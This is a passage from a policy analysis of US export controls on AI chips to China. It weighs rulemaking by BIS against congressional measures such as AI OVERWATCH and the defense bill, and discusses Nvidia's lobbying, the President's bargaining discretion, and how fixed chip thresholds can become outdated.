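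The senators also invited Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who is responsible for the licenses, to answer questions on December 17. The committee authorized a subpoena in case he declines.

### The President's position

President Trump has publicly supported Huang and phoned him twice while he was out of office. Vice President JD Vance offered to make officials available to reassure Nvidia's board about his return. After the hearing, a White House spokesman told Newsweek that the administration had consistently said the most advanced chips must go to American developers, "not Chinese shell companies". Two weeks earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

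None of these statements commits the President to signing or vetoing the measures. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thinks the President would have to accept almost anything in the defense bill because he wants more military spending and money for the war with Iran. In the same article, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group for secure AI, gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing and expected the White House to win some concessions in return.

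Bloomberg had reported that leaders might release the final defense bill that week. As of December 5, there were no reports of its release, a vote in either chamber, or the President's signature. If the measures do not pass before this Congress ends in early January, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Is BIS really faster?

BIS can put a finished rule into effect in days, faster than any Congress could act. But the table covers only the time after an announcement, and BIS often took much longer to decide what to do. It asked the public how to regulate rented computing in October 2023 and issued a rule 37 months later. It took almost a year to respond to the A800, and it limited the memory used in AI chips more than two years after it limited the chips themselves.

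Congress looks less slow when the time is measured from when someone identified a problem. AI OVERWATCH went from a draft to close to passage in about a year. The larger difference is that BIS eventually issued its rules, while Congress repeatedly let its bills die. Rules can also take effect sooner after they are announced than legislation can. This matters because Chinese buyers can see a bill coming for months and stock up, as they did with memory before the December 2024 control.

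BIS also has more technical knowledge, but Congress can use it. The House version of AI OVERWATCH copied BIS's definition of TPP and most of its thresholds. And technical staff do not necessarily make the main decisions under the present system. President Trump announced the H200 policy five weeks before BIS wrote the rule for it.

### Which form is easier to lobby?

Nvidia has influenced both branches. In Congress it defeated the GAIN AI Act by persuading leaders to leave the measure out of a long bill, which is usually easier than getting a measure passed. Because legislation needs many approvals, the process favors whoever wants to keep the current policy. This helps chip companies when sales are unrestricted, but hurts them once a restriction is law, because repealing it would require majorities in both chambers and a presidential signature, or a veto override.

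A company can change executive policy by persuading a few officials, but a competitor or someone else may then persuade them to change it again. License applicants also negotiate in private under ECRA's confidentiality rules, while members of Congress must vote in public.

The defense bill weakens that last advantage. Leaders negotiate the final text behind closed doors, and most members get a single vote on a package worth more than a trillion dollars. A voter could not tell from that vote whether a senator supported limits on servicing ASML's machines. AI OVERWATCH would make BIS give two committees its reasons for a license, which ECRA does not generally require. But those reasons would not go to the public, so outsiders might learn little more than they do now.

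### What bargaining is worth

Executive discretion is most useful when the President needs to offer a foreign government a concession quickly, as in the rare earth truce of October 2025. If Congress had written the Affiliates Rule into law, the President could not have offered to suspend it unless the statute let him.

A fixed rule can also help a negotiator. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that giving up the power to concede can strengthen a bargaining position, because the other side stops asking. If Congress bans Blackwell sales for 18 months, President Xi has nothing to gain by demanding them from President Trump during that time. Such a ban would have addressed a worry that Senate Democrats raised when the two leaders met in September 2026. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) described their efforts to press Trump over his dealings with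 Xi.

AI OVERWATCH would limit the President's discretion only temporarily. If he signed it in late December 2026 and the ban lasted exactly 18 months, it would expire in June 2028, about seven months before his term ends. The current policy on H200s would also survive in some form, subject to the new certifications. He could therefore still bargain to some extent over older chips, but not over the best ones until 2028. That division seems sensible, because a mistaken concession on less advanced chips would do less harm.

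Statutes can also cause sudden disruption. If the final bill kept the House clause ending existing licenses, companies would lose permission to ship any of the nearly 880,000 chips approved by May 2026 that they had not yet shipped. The change would be as abrupt as the H20 letter, although companies would have had a year of public warning.

### Do statutes go out of date?

Chips improve so quickly that a limit Congress set in 2026 could cover ordinary products a few years later. It might also keep American companies from selling chips that Chinese manufacturers could already match. Huawei's planned Ascend 950DT is well above the 4,800 threshold in the House text.

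Details other than performance can also become outdated. The same bill listed Venezuela as a country of concern "under the regime of Nicolas Maduro Moros", and American forces captured Maduro 16 days after the bill's introduction.

This is a good argument against writing detailed numbers into a permanent law, but a less persuasive defense of BIS. The agency could have raised its main speed threshold at any time but never has. The 18-month ban also reduces the problem because it expires, and by then Blackwell chips will be less advanced relative to newer ones.

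The House text lets BIS change the technical limits, but only from 18 months after the national security strategy and with a majority vote of the interagency Operating Committee. The bill is also easier to tighten than to loosen, because it covers any product that BIS classifies under 3A090 as well as any chip above its own fixed limits. BIS could apparently extend the law to a new workaround like the A800 immediately by amending 3A090, without waiting for Congress. But if BIS removed a chip from 3A090 because it had become harmless, the fixed limits would still apply until the waiting period ended, and lifting them sooner might require Congress to act.
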